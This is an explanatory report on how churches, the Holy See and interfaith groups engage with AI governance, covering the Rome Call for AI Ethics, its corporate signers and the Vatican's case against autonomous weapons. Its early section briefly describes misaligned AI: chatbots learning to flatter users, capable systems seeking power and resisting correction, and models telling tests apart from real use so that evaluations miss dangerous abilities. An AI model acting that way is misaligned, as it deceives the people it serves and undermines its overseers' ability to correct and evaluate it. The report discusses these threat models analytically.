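# Religious Institutions and Faith Leaders in Coalitions on Advanced AI

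## Why religious bodies and AI safety advocates came into contact

Since 2020, churches, evangelical associations, interfaith groups and the Holy See (the central government of the Catholic Church) have joined the public debate over how companies and governments should develop artificial intelligence. Their leaders have published declarations, lobbied legislatures, spoken to diplomats and met with AI companies. While doing this work, they have met AI safety advocates, the people and organisations working to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it.

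The contact came about partly because AI safety advocates sought it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, was publishing essays by religious thinkers by May 2024 and helped run a workshop on faith and AI in Cambridge that July. The institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* justifies this work on the grounds that most people on Earth follow a traditional religion, yet the people who make strategic decisions about AI seldom hear from them. When two evangelical ministers wrote to President Trump about AI in May 2025, representatives of the institute passed the letter to journalists, and TIME took it as a sign of growing ties between religious and safety groups.

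Clergy also had their own reasons. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told the columnist Tim Higgins, in Mint's *AI has a god problem*, that anxiety about AI outranks every other worry he has heard in roughly fifty years of preaching. His congregation has about 150 people, so this is weak evidence by itself. But Baptist Press, the Southern Baptist news service, reported a survey of Protestant churchgoers in which about six in ten were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28 percent were not, and 11 percent were unsure. That result does not show whether they also fear human extinction.

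### What the advocates fear and ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a skilled human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, defines AGI similarly and classes it as hypothetical. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task, though campaigners differ on the threshold. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a release for the Future of Life Institute, applies the word to AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A machine could meet that definition and still fail at some tasks that a child finds easy.

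Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend for it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways developers can fail at this. They may train the system toward a stand-in for what they want. For example, a chatbot rewarded for pleasing its users may learn to flatter them. Or the system may learn a goal that fits all its training examples but departs from the intended one in a new situation. These faults are often only a nuisance in a chatbot, but advocates worry about them in a system that can plan over long periods, act without supervision and outthink its operators.

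The argument that misaligned AI could lead to disaster is roughly that a system can pursue almost any long-range goal better if it has money and computing power and nobody switches it off. A highly capable misaligned system would therefore have a reason to gather power and resist correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects several versions of this reasoning. Carlsmith works through the case for power-seeking from first principles. Cotra claims that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI probably ends in loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. Aguirre, who is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. These are all threat models, or reasoned accounts of how harm could arise, and a reader can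 follow the logic and still think the outcome unlikely.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The harm could come from misuse as well as malfunction. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also describe a slower route, "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

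This slower route is probably closest to what clergy and theologians tend to fear. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, Noreen Herzfeld, a scholar of religion and computing, argued that AI could make war move too fast for human deliberation, leaving nobody answerable for the killing. She urged religious leaders to keep insisting on human decision-makers, a demand that an AI safety advocate could support without sharing any of her other beliefs.

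The advocates' best-known demand is a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute launched the call on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that this was a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense". In Hardin's release, he described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The distinction matters for later coalitions because someone who would refuse a permanent halt can still support a conditional one.

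Advocates also want outsiders to test the strongest models, with enough access to find dangerous abilities before release. Current testing practices partly support their case. Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management remains voluntary. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

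AI safety advocates also want an international agreement that would slow all competitors together, because a company or country that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. TIME reported in 2025 that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first. In September 2025, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, joined a working group at the Vatican that addressed an appeal for "moral red lines" on AI to Pope Leo XIV, according to the institute.

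### What a church can add to a coalition

Computer scientists took such an appeal to a pope partly because so many people are religious. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) reports that 75.8 percent of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020. Christians numbered 2.3 billion, or 28.8 percent of humanity, and Muslims made up 25.6 percent. The institute's own figure for the religious share of the population is higher, at about 84 percent.

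Such totals make any coalition that cites them look larger than it is. They count people who name a religion on a census form, who may never have heard a sermon on AI, let alone agreed with one. Religious populations are also unevenly distributed. Pew Research Center estimates that 90 percent of China's population has no religious affiliation, so faith leaders have few followers to mobilise in one of the two countries at the centre of the AI race.

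Religious bodies' institutions are a firmer asset than their membership numbers. Africanews' *L'Afrique compte désormais plus de catholiques que l'Europe, selon le Vatican* (2026) gives the latest Catholic totals: 1.422 billion members, 103,666 primary schools, 51,810 secondary schools and 5,397 hospitals. The previous year's edition of the same statistics, Agenzia Fides' *Catholic Church Statistics 2025*, counted about 57 million pupils in the primary and secondary schools. A bishop with views on AI tutors or diagnostic software can start with the schools and hospitals his own Church runs, and no AI safety group has anything comparable.

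Religious bodies also reach people who distrust both governments and technology companies. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian who spoke alongside Herzfeld at the Council on Foreign Relations, said religious bodies have networks among the poor and can provide "trusted spaces" for discussing AI. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Higgins that churches are good at giving people a way to advocate, especially in regions like her own Midwest.

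In Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*, the anthropologist Webb Keane objects to treating religion as a rule book from which outsiders can extract principles. The moral authority of different traditions is hard to combine because they contradict one another, and some are not seen by their followers mainly as systems of ethics. A coalition that claims the support of "religion" usually has the support of particular people on one issue.

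Unlike other religious bodies, the Holy See has diplomatic standing. International law recognises it as a party that can send envoys and sign treaties, with Vatican City as its territory. The Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026) counts 184 states that maintain relations with it, as well as the European Union and the Order of Malta. This gives people who want an international agreement on AI a channel into almost every foreign ministry, though the Holy See cannot make a government agree.

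Access to politicians matters most in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. The two ministers who wrote to Trump, Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore, had standing with him that few safety researchers had. Rodriguez spoke at his first inauguration, and Moore served on the evangelical board of his first campaign. TIME reported at the time that the president's AI advisers largely dismissed alignment risks. Catholic bishops have their own access to legislators. In the *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), several committee chairmen of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops asked Congress for a regulatory framework based on ethical principles.

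### Who speaks for whom

A headline such as "the Church calls for limits on AI" can refer to documents with very different levels of authority. An encyclical is a papal teaching letter, among the most authoritative documents a pope issues. Under Church law, Catholics are expected to give religious assent to what a pope teaches on faith and morals, even when he does not claim infallibility. They have more room to disagree with his judgement on a particular policy. Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026.

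A note from a Vatican department ranks below a pope's own teaching letter. Two departments wrote *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's long note on AI of January 2025. Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication but did not issue it as a teaching letter of his own. Neither kind of document binds companies or governments.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, consists of self-governing congregations and has no bishops. Delegates vote on resolutions at an annual meeting. A resolution records the opinion of the delegates who attended that year and does not bind congregations or their pastors. In 2023 the delegates adopted a resolution on AI, which Baptist Press calls the first statement on the subject by any denomination. It gives politicians some indication of Baptist opinion.

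In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published a statement of principles on AI with more than 70 signers. Critics found its theology too narrow. According to the ERLC, the drafters replied that the narrowness was deliberate because they did not claim to speak for all evangelicals.

An interfaith statement binds only its signers, and only in conscience. Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* describes one from a summit in Rome, signed by individuals such as Kristine Torjesen, president of the science-and-faith organisation BioLogos. Such signatures lend prestige without committing an institution. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, but that did not make the prohibition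 it called for Catholic teaching. Signing as an individual is useful because a person can go further than his church is ready to go.

### Dignity, the image of God and Catholic social doctrine

Nearly all of these documents appeal to human dignity, meaning a worth that every person has by existing, whatever their abilities or output. For Jews and Christians, it rests on the claim in Genesis 1:26–27 that God made humans in his own image. The National Association of Evangelicals, an American umbrella body, concludes from that passage that those who develop, deploy and regulate AI must uphold the dignity of every person. Southern Baptist leaders also infer, in Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), that people differ fundamentally from machines because people bear God's image.

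Catholic social doctrine is the Church's body of teaching on the economy, politics and society. Besides dignity, it has three main principles. The common good is the set of conditions that allow all people and groups to flourish. Solidarity is the duty people owe one another, above all to the weak. Subsidiarity means that the smallest competent body, such as a family or town, should make decisions, and larger bodies should help when it cannot cope. Modern popes have built up this teaching since 1891, when Leo XIII wrote on the condition of industrial workers.

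These ideas only partly overlap with the advocates' concerns. If worth does not depend on ability, superintelligence would not diminish anyone's dignity by outperforming people. But a perfectly aligned system could still trouble a believer. Many Catholics would see a grave failure of justice if a system did exactly what its owners intended and killed nobody but left most people without work, even though the catastrophe that safety advocates fear would not have happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their definition of alignment that it leaves open whose intentions count. Herzfeld asked her audience, "alignment with whose values?", and answered that religious leaders should speak up so that their values carry more weight.

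### Four tests for a religious intervention

A demand has force when an outsider could tell that someone had broken it, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, has backed two texts that differ sharply in this respect. The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence and sets conditions for lifting it. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, the interfaith text from Rome, which participants at a summit in Athens reaffirmed in 2026, centres on five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. A company could profess all five while continuing to build superintelligence.

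It also matters who joined and in what capacity. A bishops' conference acting as a body commits more than a bishop signing as a private person. A text signed only by clergy is a petition. It becomes at least a promise, though perhaps a vague one, when AI companies or governments also sign it, because they are the parties who would have to change their behaviour.

Signing a statement is stronger evidence of conviction when the signer has something to lose. Many signers risk nothing by endorsing dignity, since few people object to it. A religious leader takes a risk when the demand offends his own members, his donors or a friendly administration. That can easily happen with AI. Hutchinson, despite his unease, told Higgins that he agrees with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. With companies, the worry is ethics washing, which means adopting ethical language or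 pledges to gain reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. A pledge is much harder to dismiss as ethics washing if it requires a firm to drop a product or a contract.

The last test, what changed afterwards, is the hardest to apply. Legislators who hear from bishops also hear from parents, unions and the companies, so a law passed after a religious declaration may not have resulted from it. Better evidence would be an official who credits the religious campaign by name, a bill that uses the campaign's wording, or a company that gives up something it had previously defended.

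## The Rome Call for AI Ethics and its corporate signatories

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short statement of principles that a Vatican academy, two technology companies, a United Nations agency and an Italian minister signed on 28 February 2020. The companies have had more than six years to act on it, so it is a good case for studying whether an ethical pledge to a religious body changes what a company does.

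The Rome Call grew out of a 2018 speech on AI ethics by Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI. A senior Microsoft representative in Italy attended, and the two began meeting regularly, according to The Washington Post (2024). They brought in Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank. Paglia wanted to take the academy beyond its core subjects, such as the ethics of stem cell research.

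In February 2019 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, visited Pope Francis. He and Paglia told the pope that they would sponsor a prize for the best doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics. America (2019), a Jesuit magazine, reported that the winner would receive 6,000 euros, an invitation to Microsoft's headquarters, and a chance to present the thesis at the academy's assembly in Rome in February 2020. Smith said he would attend the assembly, and the Rome Call was signed that same month.

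The text names no author. According to the Vatican's releases, the academy conceived it, while Catholic Review reports that Benanti and Smith met while working on it. So Microsoft probably helped shape the principles before signing them, though it is unclear how much of the wording it contributed.

The RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican body that now promotes the Call, lists five signatories in its release *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). They were Paglia, Smith, IBM's executive vice president John Kelly III, minister of innovation Paola Pisano for the Italian government, and Dongyu Qu, head of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Pisano's signature did not make the Call Italian law. Francis did not sign, but Paglia read out a speech the pope had prepared, and RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) notes that Francis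 endorsed the Call in a letter, though this did not make it papal teaching.

### What a signer takes on

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has three parts, on ethics, education and rights, and ends with six principles. It is strikingly secular for a Vatican academy's text. It cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights three times and refers to human dignity, but never mentions God or the image of God. This made the Call easy for IBM to sign in 2020 and for Buddhists to sign in 2024.

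The ethics part of the Rome Call requires technological progress to include everyone, aim at the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. These requirements are too broad to test. The same part sets two more definite duties: people must know when they are interacting with a machine, and nobody may use AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable. An outsider could catch a company breaking the disclosure duty by finding a chatbot that poses as a human agent.

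The Rome Call's education section commits signatories to developing curricula that combine the humanities, science and technology. It also calls for older people to have access to lifelong learning, and to offline services as other services move online, and for AI to help people with disabilities learn and live more independently. Most of this is work for governments and schools, though software companies can help pay for it.

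The rights section of the Rome Call comes closest to policy. It calls for new regulation of technologies that put human rights at higher risk, such as facial recognition. It also proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision as well as its purpose. For example, a bank that used AI to refuse a loan would have to tell the applicant what had counted against them. However, the signers agreed only that it was essential to "consider some form of" this duty.

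The drafters call their approach "algor-ethics", now usually written "algorethics", a word that The Washington Post credits to Benanti. It means ethics by design, the idea that developers should settle ethical questions while they build a system rather than wait for complaints. The six principles that define this approach exist in two versions, the 2020 text and a shorter one on the Call's website, presented in RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*. Neither version sets out procedures, so the last column below gives only what the wording most plausibly implies.

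| Principle | Text of 2020 | Website version | What a signer would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Systems must "in principle" be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand them | Tell people how a system reaches its results |
| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, so that all can benefit | Systems must not discriminate against anyone | Design for groups that products often neglect |
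| Accountability ("responsibility" in 2020) | Designers and deployers must act responsibly and transparently | Someone must always answer for what a machine does | Name a person or office that answers for harm |
| Impartiality | Nobody should create bias or act on it | Systems must not follow or create bias | Test for skewed results and correct them |
| Reliability | Systems must be able to work reliably | AI must be reliable | Test before release and keep monitoring |
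| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same | Protect data and limit its use |

The two versions differ most on accountability. One calls for acting "responsibly", which a company could claim to have done after almost any accident. The other requires that someone always answer for the machine, so a company cannot blame the algorithm. The 2020 text also makes a weaker commitment. Its sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics, while signatories on the website commit to "follow and comply with" the principles.

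The Rome Call's transparency principle requires AI systems to be explainable "in principle". A strict reading would rule out large language models, because nobody can yet fully explain why they give one answer and not another. Microsoft and IBM both sell such models, so they evidently read the principle less strictly, which the words "in principle" allow.

### From five signers to eleven religions

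Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021 as an arm of the academy to spread the Call. The main follow-up to the Call's education part came in October 2022, when the academy, IBM and the University of Notre Dame held a two-day meeting for universities. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* describes the meeting.

Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. The FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) pictures Paglia there with Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, secretary general of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. Smith and a vice-president of IBM apparently attended too, since Francis greeted them by name in his *Address to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023).

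Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was the next large company to sign. Its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed on 24 April 2024 after an audience with the pope, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed six days later, according to Light of Truth's *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome call for AI ethics*.

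The largest religious signing took place on 10 July 2024 in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. The Holy See Press Office's release, *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), reports eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants over two days. Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís took part alongside Christians, Jews and Muslims. Religions for Peace Japan's version of the release, also titled *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), lists Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism as well. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco sent senior representatives to observe.

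The organisers described the Call as "representative of most people on the planet", because leaders from all major religions had signed it. Like other religious head counts, this claim includes followers who had no say in the matter. But leaders with very different beliefs about God and the soul did accept the same six principles at Hiroshima, which shows that the Call's secular wording can be acceptable across religions.

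Two further documents came out of the meeting. Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI, which the organisers had said would become an integral part of the Call. The full text, in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, applies each of the Call's principles to generative systems. Transparency requires that users be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, and accountability requires technical standards for tracing where a picture or recording came from. These are the easiest demands in the Call to check, because anyone can see whether a generated video carries a label. The other document, the Hiroshima Appeal, called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts.

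Two more American technology companies have since signed the Call. The chip designer Qualcomm signed in June 2025, and the business software company Salesforce signed on 27 October 2025. Smaller organizations have also kept joining. The RenAIssance Foundation's list of civil-society supporters has entries up to January 2026 and includes a Muslim association and a school in Dallas.

### The developers who have not signed

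Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models have not signed the Rome Call. Fortune (2020) noted at the launch that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) names Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier technology signers, but not Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. That list is only illustrative, but the foundation has publicised even the signature of a school in Dallas, so it would very likely have announced Google's.

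Microsoft is a partial exception because it has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but its signature does not commit OpenAI to anything. Executives can also be heard at the Vatican without signing, since some meet Church officials at private gatherings such as the Minerva Dialogues.

The academy has turned away at least one company that asked to join. Paglia told The Washington Post that it refused Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, "because we don't really know" what the people in charge there think. He did not cite a breach of any principle.

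### The charge of ethics washing

The Call has faced doubts about enforcement since its launch. Fortune predicted that critics would find it vague and impractical, as they had found other AI charters, and Fox Business' *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation* said it was unclear how signatories would put the principles into practice.

The charge rests on the argument that a signature is informative to the public only if companies with no intention of changing would hesitate to sign. Such companies have little reason to hesitate over the Rome Call, because its duties are loose, no outside party checks compliance, and signing brings good publicity.

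The foundation's own summary is especially loose. It allows a company to use AI to raise profits or replace workers as long as neither is the "sole goal", and hardly any company has a sole goal. A company that replaced half its staff to raise profits would still comply if it also hoped to serve its customers better.

According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us*, endorsing organisations must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote the Call in their field, give it visibility, and report on the initiatives they take. Applicants must also have no policies that are incompatible with the principles. But the companies do the reporting themselves, and the foundation's terms include no outside audit, deadline or penalty. Michigan Public (2024) describes the commitments as voluntary.

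The rewards for signing include a ceremony at the Vatican, a mention on the foundation's website and sometimes an audience with the pope. Salesforce's president, Sabastian Niles, promoted Agentforce, one of the company's AI products, in his statement at the signing. According to The Washington Post, Microsoft and some other companies seemed eager for the Church's approval while governments were considering rules that could limit their business.

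The companies' own remarks support the critics' argument. Robbins said the principles "align with Cisco's core belief" about trust in technology. IBM says the same six principles appear in its Principles for Trust and Transparency. If the companies already held these views, the Call required nothing new of them.

All this makes the signatures weak evidence of sincerity, though it doesn't prove that the signers are insincere. Critics sometimes also suspect that voluntary charters exist to keep legislators away. That is harder to argue about the Rome Call, because its signers agreed that legal regulation is sometimes indispensable, although a company can favour regulation in general and still lobby against each actual bill.

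### Shared language and access

At the signing, Paglia called the Call a starting point and a first attempt at ethical criteria with common reference points, which would help to develop "a common language to interpret what is human". He also said that joining would require concessions from companies in how they develop and distribute their products, though he gave no example. If the Call was a starting point, an audit in 2020 would have been premature, because the parties did not yet agree on what an auditor should look for.

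Defenders can also point to access to companies and governments. Paglia has made official visits to Microsoft's headquarters and IBM's offices. Benanti joined the UN's advisory body on AI and became influential in Italy's national AI policy. The Washington Post reports that the Call informed discussions among the Group of Seven (G7) governments about a code of conduct for AI developers. In June 2024, Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit.

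The access is real, but it is hard to say how much came from the Call. Benanti is a trained engineer and might have reached the UN without it, and popes can usually get a hearing from heads of government without a corporate pledge. The results at the G7 were also modest. The leaders announced a label for companies that agree to develop AI safely and follow guidelines on reporting risks, but the reporting is voluntary. Companies also gain access to the Vatican. Smith, whose company runs one of the world's most sophisticated lobbying operations, called Microsoft and the Vatican "a perfect combination".

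### Did the Call change a decision?

Smith told The Washington Post that Microsoft had built technology that could replicate anyone's voice from a few seconds of audio, but had chosen not to release it. The newspaper presents this as an example of the Vatican's views influencing a business decision, and it is the best-known candidate for such influence.

In the words quoted, Smith claimed only that the Rome principles helped Microsoft to take "a broad-minded approach" to AI and provided a humanistic frame. He did not say that anyone consulted the Call before deciding about the voice tool, or that Microsoft would have released the tool without it. None of the six principles forbids voice cloning, and fear of fraud, lawsuits or fake recordings of politicians could have led to the same choice. The Call may well have informed Microsoft's thinking, but Smith is an interested witness and his statement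 does not establish that it changed the outcome.

A second Microsoft decision has a clearer link to the text. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said that the Call's emphasis on inclusion had influenced the decision to start a fellowship for researchers and civil-society leaders, largely from the Global South. The fellows have helped Microsoft develop tests of AI models in several languages. Crampton named both the principle and its effect, which is the kind of evidence the Call's defenders need. But the fellowship costs little for a company of Microsoft's size, and it didn't stop Microsoft from doing anything it wanted to do.

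In June 2020, less than four months after Kelly signed the Rome Call, which singled out facial recognition, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. His stated reasons don't suggest that the Call prompted the decision. In the passage quoted in Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, Krishna said that IBM opposed uses such as mass surveillance and racial profiling, and he cited its own Principles of Trust and Transparency but not the Call. An IBM representative added that the company had made its decisions over several months, so the discussion may have started before the signing. IBM also went further than the Call, whose signatories asked for regulation of the technology but did not ask companies to abandon it.

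IBM's principles and the Call's are the same six, so a defender could argue that Krishna was using the shared language without naming its source. That is possible, but it also means he could have made the same announcement if the Call had never existed. Of the three decisions, the fellowship, which required the least of Microsoft, is the most clearly linked to the Call, and IBM's withdrawal from a line of business is the least clearly linked. The Call did give companies and the Vatican something to talk about, as its defenders say, but its critics are right that there is still no good example of a signer giving up something valuable because of it.

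Catholic leaders now say that principles are not enough. On 30 October 2026, Leo XIV told AI researchers that many of the right ethical principles are already known, but that institutions able to apply them are missing (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability mechanisms. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, who had succeeded Paglia and welcomed Salesforce's signature a year earlier, spoke at the same meeting. Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* reports that he wanted to turn ethical principles into tools for evaluation and governance.

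### Nothing on loss of control

The Rome Call deals with how people design AI and use it on one another. Neither the 2020 text nor the Hiroshima Addendum mentions AGI, superintelligence or AI that escapes human control. Neither requires developers to test for dangerous abilities or keep the means to shut a system down, or sets a point at which they should stop building.

A few phrases in the Rome Call come close to addressing advanced AI. It expresses the hope that AI will support people and not gradually replace them with "technologies that behave like rational actors but are in no way human". An AI safety advocate might read this as a warning about slowly handing decisions over to machines. But the foundation's later summary refers to replacement "in the workplace", which suggests that the worry was mainly about jobs. The principle of reliability could in theory cover a system that pursues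 the wrong goal, but it applies equally to spam filters and superintelligence and gives no guidance about the latter.

This omission was unremarkable in 2020, because few politicians or companies were discussing loss of control, but it is harder to excuse in 2024. The signers met in Hiroshima, a city that a single bomb had destroyed, yet the addendum they received covers fake images, bias, privacy and cultural diversity. Benanti, who presented it, knew of larger dangers, since a few weeks earlier The Washington Post had quoted him warning that spreading AI everywhere without political decisions could multiply inequality and bioweapons.

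The academy has since moved closer to the safety advocates. The Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that it organised the October 2026 meeting with the Future of Life Institute. Leo XIV told the participants that a trustworthy system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. The Rome Call does not currently require its signatories to agree with that view.

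## The Holy See's campaign for a binding treaty and limits on AI weapons

The Rome Call asks companies to hold themselves to a set of principles. The Holy See has also called for two treaties that would bind governments. Pope Francis proposed one on AI in general in 2024. The other would cover autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade.

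### What the Holy See can bring to a negotiation

The Holy See is a permanent observer at the United Nations, so its envoys can address the General Assembly but cannot vote there. It has more equal standing under the treaties it has joined, including the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW dates from the early 1980s and, as Payne explains in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, restricts weapons such as land mines that endanger civilians.

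The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so the Holy See can formally block a text as easily as Russia can. But it has no army it could agree to limit in exchange for limits on another country's, and no market it could close to a government that refuses to agree. It can submit proposals and host meetings, but otherwise it depends on persuasion.

### A treaty on AI "in its many forms"

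In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis urged governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI in its many forms, to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm. Taken literally, this request covers hospital software and credit scoring along with weapons and the most powerful general models.

He left most of the treaty's contents undefined, including which systems should face the strictest rules, who would inspect them, and what would happen to a country that broke it. An AI safety advocate could read the message as calling for a limit on training dangerous models, while a consumer lawyer could read it as calling for a right to appeal against a refused loan. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature later that year, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and leaves out national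 defence.

Francis was more specific about weapons in his June 2024 speech to the G7, where he urged leaders to reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and to ban their use, according to Catholic World Report's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots*. He also warned against "dooming" people to depend on "the choices of machines", a warning that applied to more than weapons. In July 2025, Leo XIV's first message to a UN summit on AI asked for regulatory frameworks centred on the human person, a looser request than a treaty (full text: The Catholic Herald, *Artificial Intelligence challenges ‘tranquility of order’*, 2025).

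### The case against autonomous weapons

The Holy See's argument in Geneva has changed little over the years. In 2021, after reports of swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones, its ambassador argued that nobody can program moral judgement into a machine. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Permanent Observer in Geneva, repeated the point in 2024. In March he insisted that people must stay in control of decisions (Merlo, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). In August he told a meeting of experts that battlefields were becoming testing grounds for ever more sophisticated weapons (Crux, *As killer robots wage war in Ukraine and Gaza*, 2024).

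At the August meeting, according to Vatican News (2024), Balestrero called for a legally binding agreement and a moratorium on developing and using the weapons. In February 2026 another Vatican diplomat, Monsignor Pacho, repeated the call for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that includes all the nuclear powers. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) notes that the conference has struggled with deadlock for years.

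At the General Assembly in September 2026, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, called for accountability in the use of autonomous weapons. The Assembly had already adopted resolutions on these weapons by large majorities, 166 to 3 in December 2024 and 164 to 6 in December 2025, according to Glavcom's *Машини* (2026). The resolutions are not binding, and the Holy See had no vote on either.

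### The encyclical's war paragraphs

Leo XIV gave these positions the authority of an encyclical in *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026, paragraphs 197 to 200). He argues that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" because armies can deploy them easily, although force should be a last resort in self-defence. He also rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents" that could tell right from wrong more consistently than people. In his view, moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of another being as a person, none of which calculation supplies. He therefore concludes that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

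A defender of autonomous weapons could answer that soldiers also kill civilians, out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, and that a machine that made fewer mistakes would save lives even without a conscience. Leo responds partly by predicting that AI will make violence easier to start, so that more people could die even if each strike were more accurate. The American bishops make the same prediction in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), though they grant that protecting soldiers is a worthy aim. The prediction is plausible, but neither text offers evidence for it. The rest of Leo's case does not depend on casualty figures, because he would object to a machine's decision to kill even if the machine were always accurate.

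Leo then sets three criteria for judging military AI:

- **Personal responsibility.** Investigators must be able to identify and check the chain of people who designed, trained, authorised and used a system, and those people must answer for their decisions.
- **Time for judgement.** Speed and efficiency must never be the main reason for an irreversible decision in war.
- **Protection of civilians.** Armies must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effects on defenceless people.

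He uses these to derive requirements that he calls non-negotiable. Every system used in war must leave a record that lets people reconstruct its decisions. Lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Governments must also agree on a shared framework, including at the international level, to curb the technological arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

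### One targeting system, judged by all three criteria

Suppose an army uses AI to find enemy fighters in a city. The system combines phone records with drone video, scores each building by how likely it is that a fighter is inside, and sends a ranked list to an officer who approves or rejects each strike. It lists 200 buildings a day, and the officer works a ten-hour shift.

One strike kills a family because the son had bought a fighter's old phone. The system meets the responsibility criterion only if investigators can find out why the building scored so highly, who chose the training data, who set the threshold score, and who approved the strike. If the developers cannot explain the score, or the army kept no records, the system fails even though an officer signed the order.

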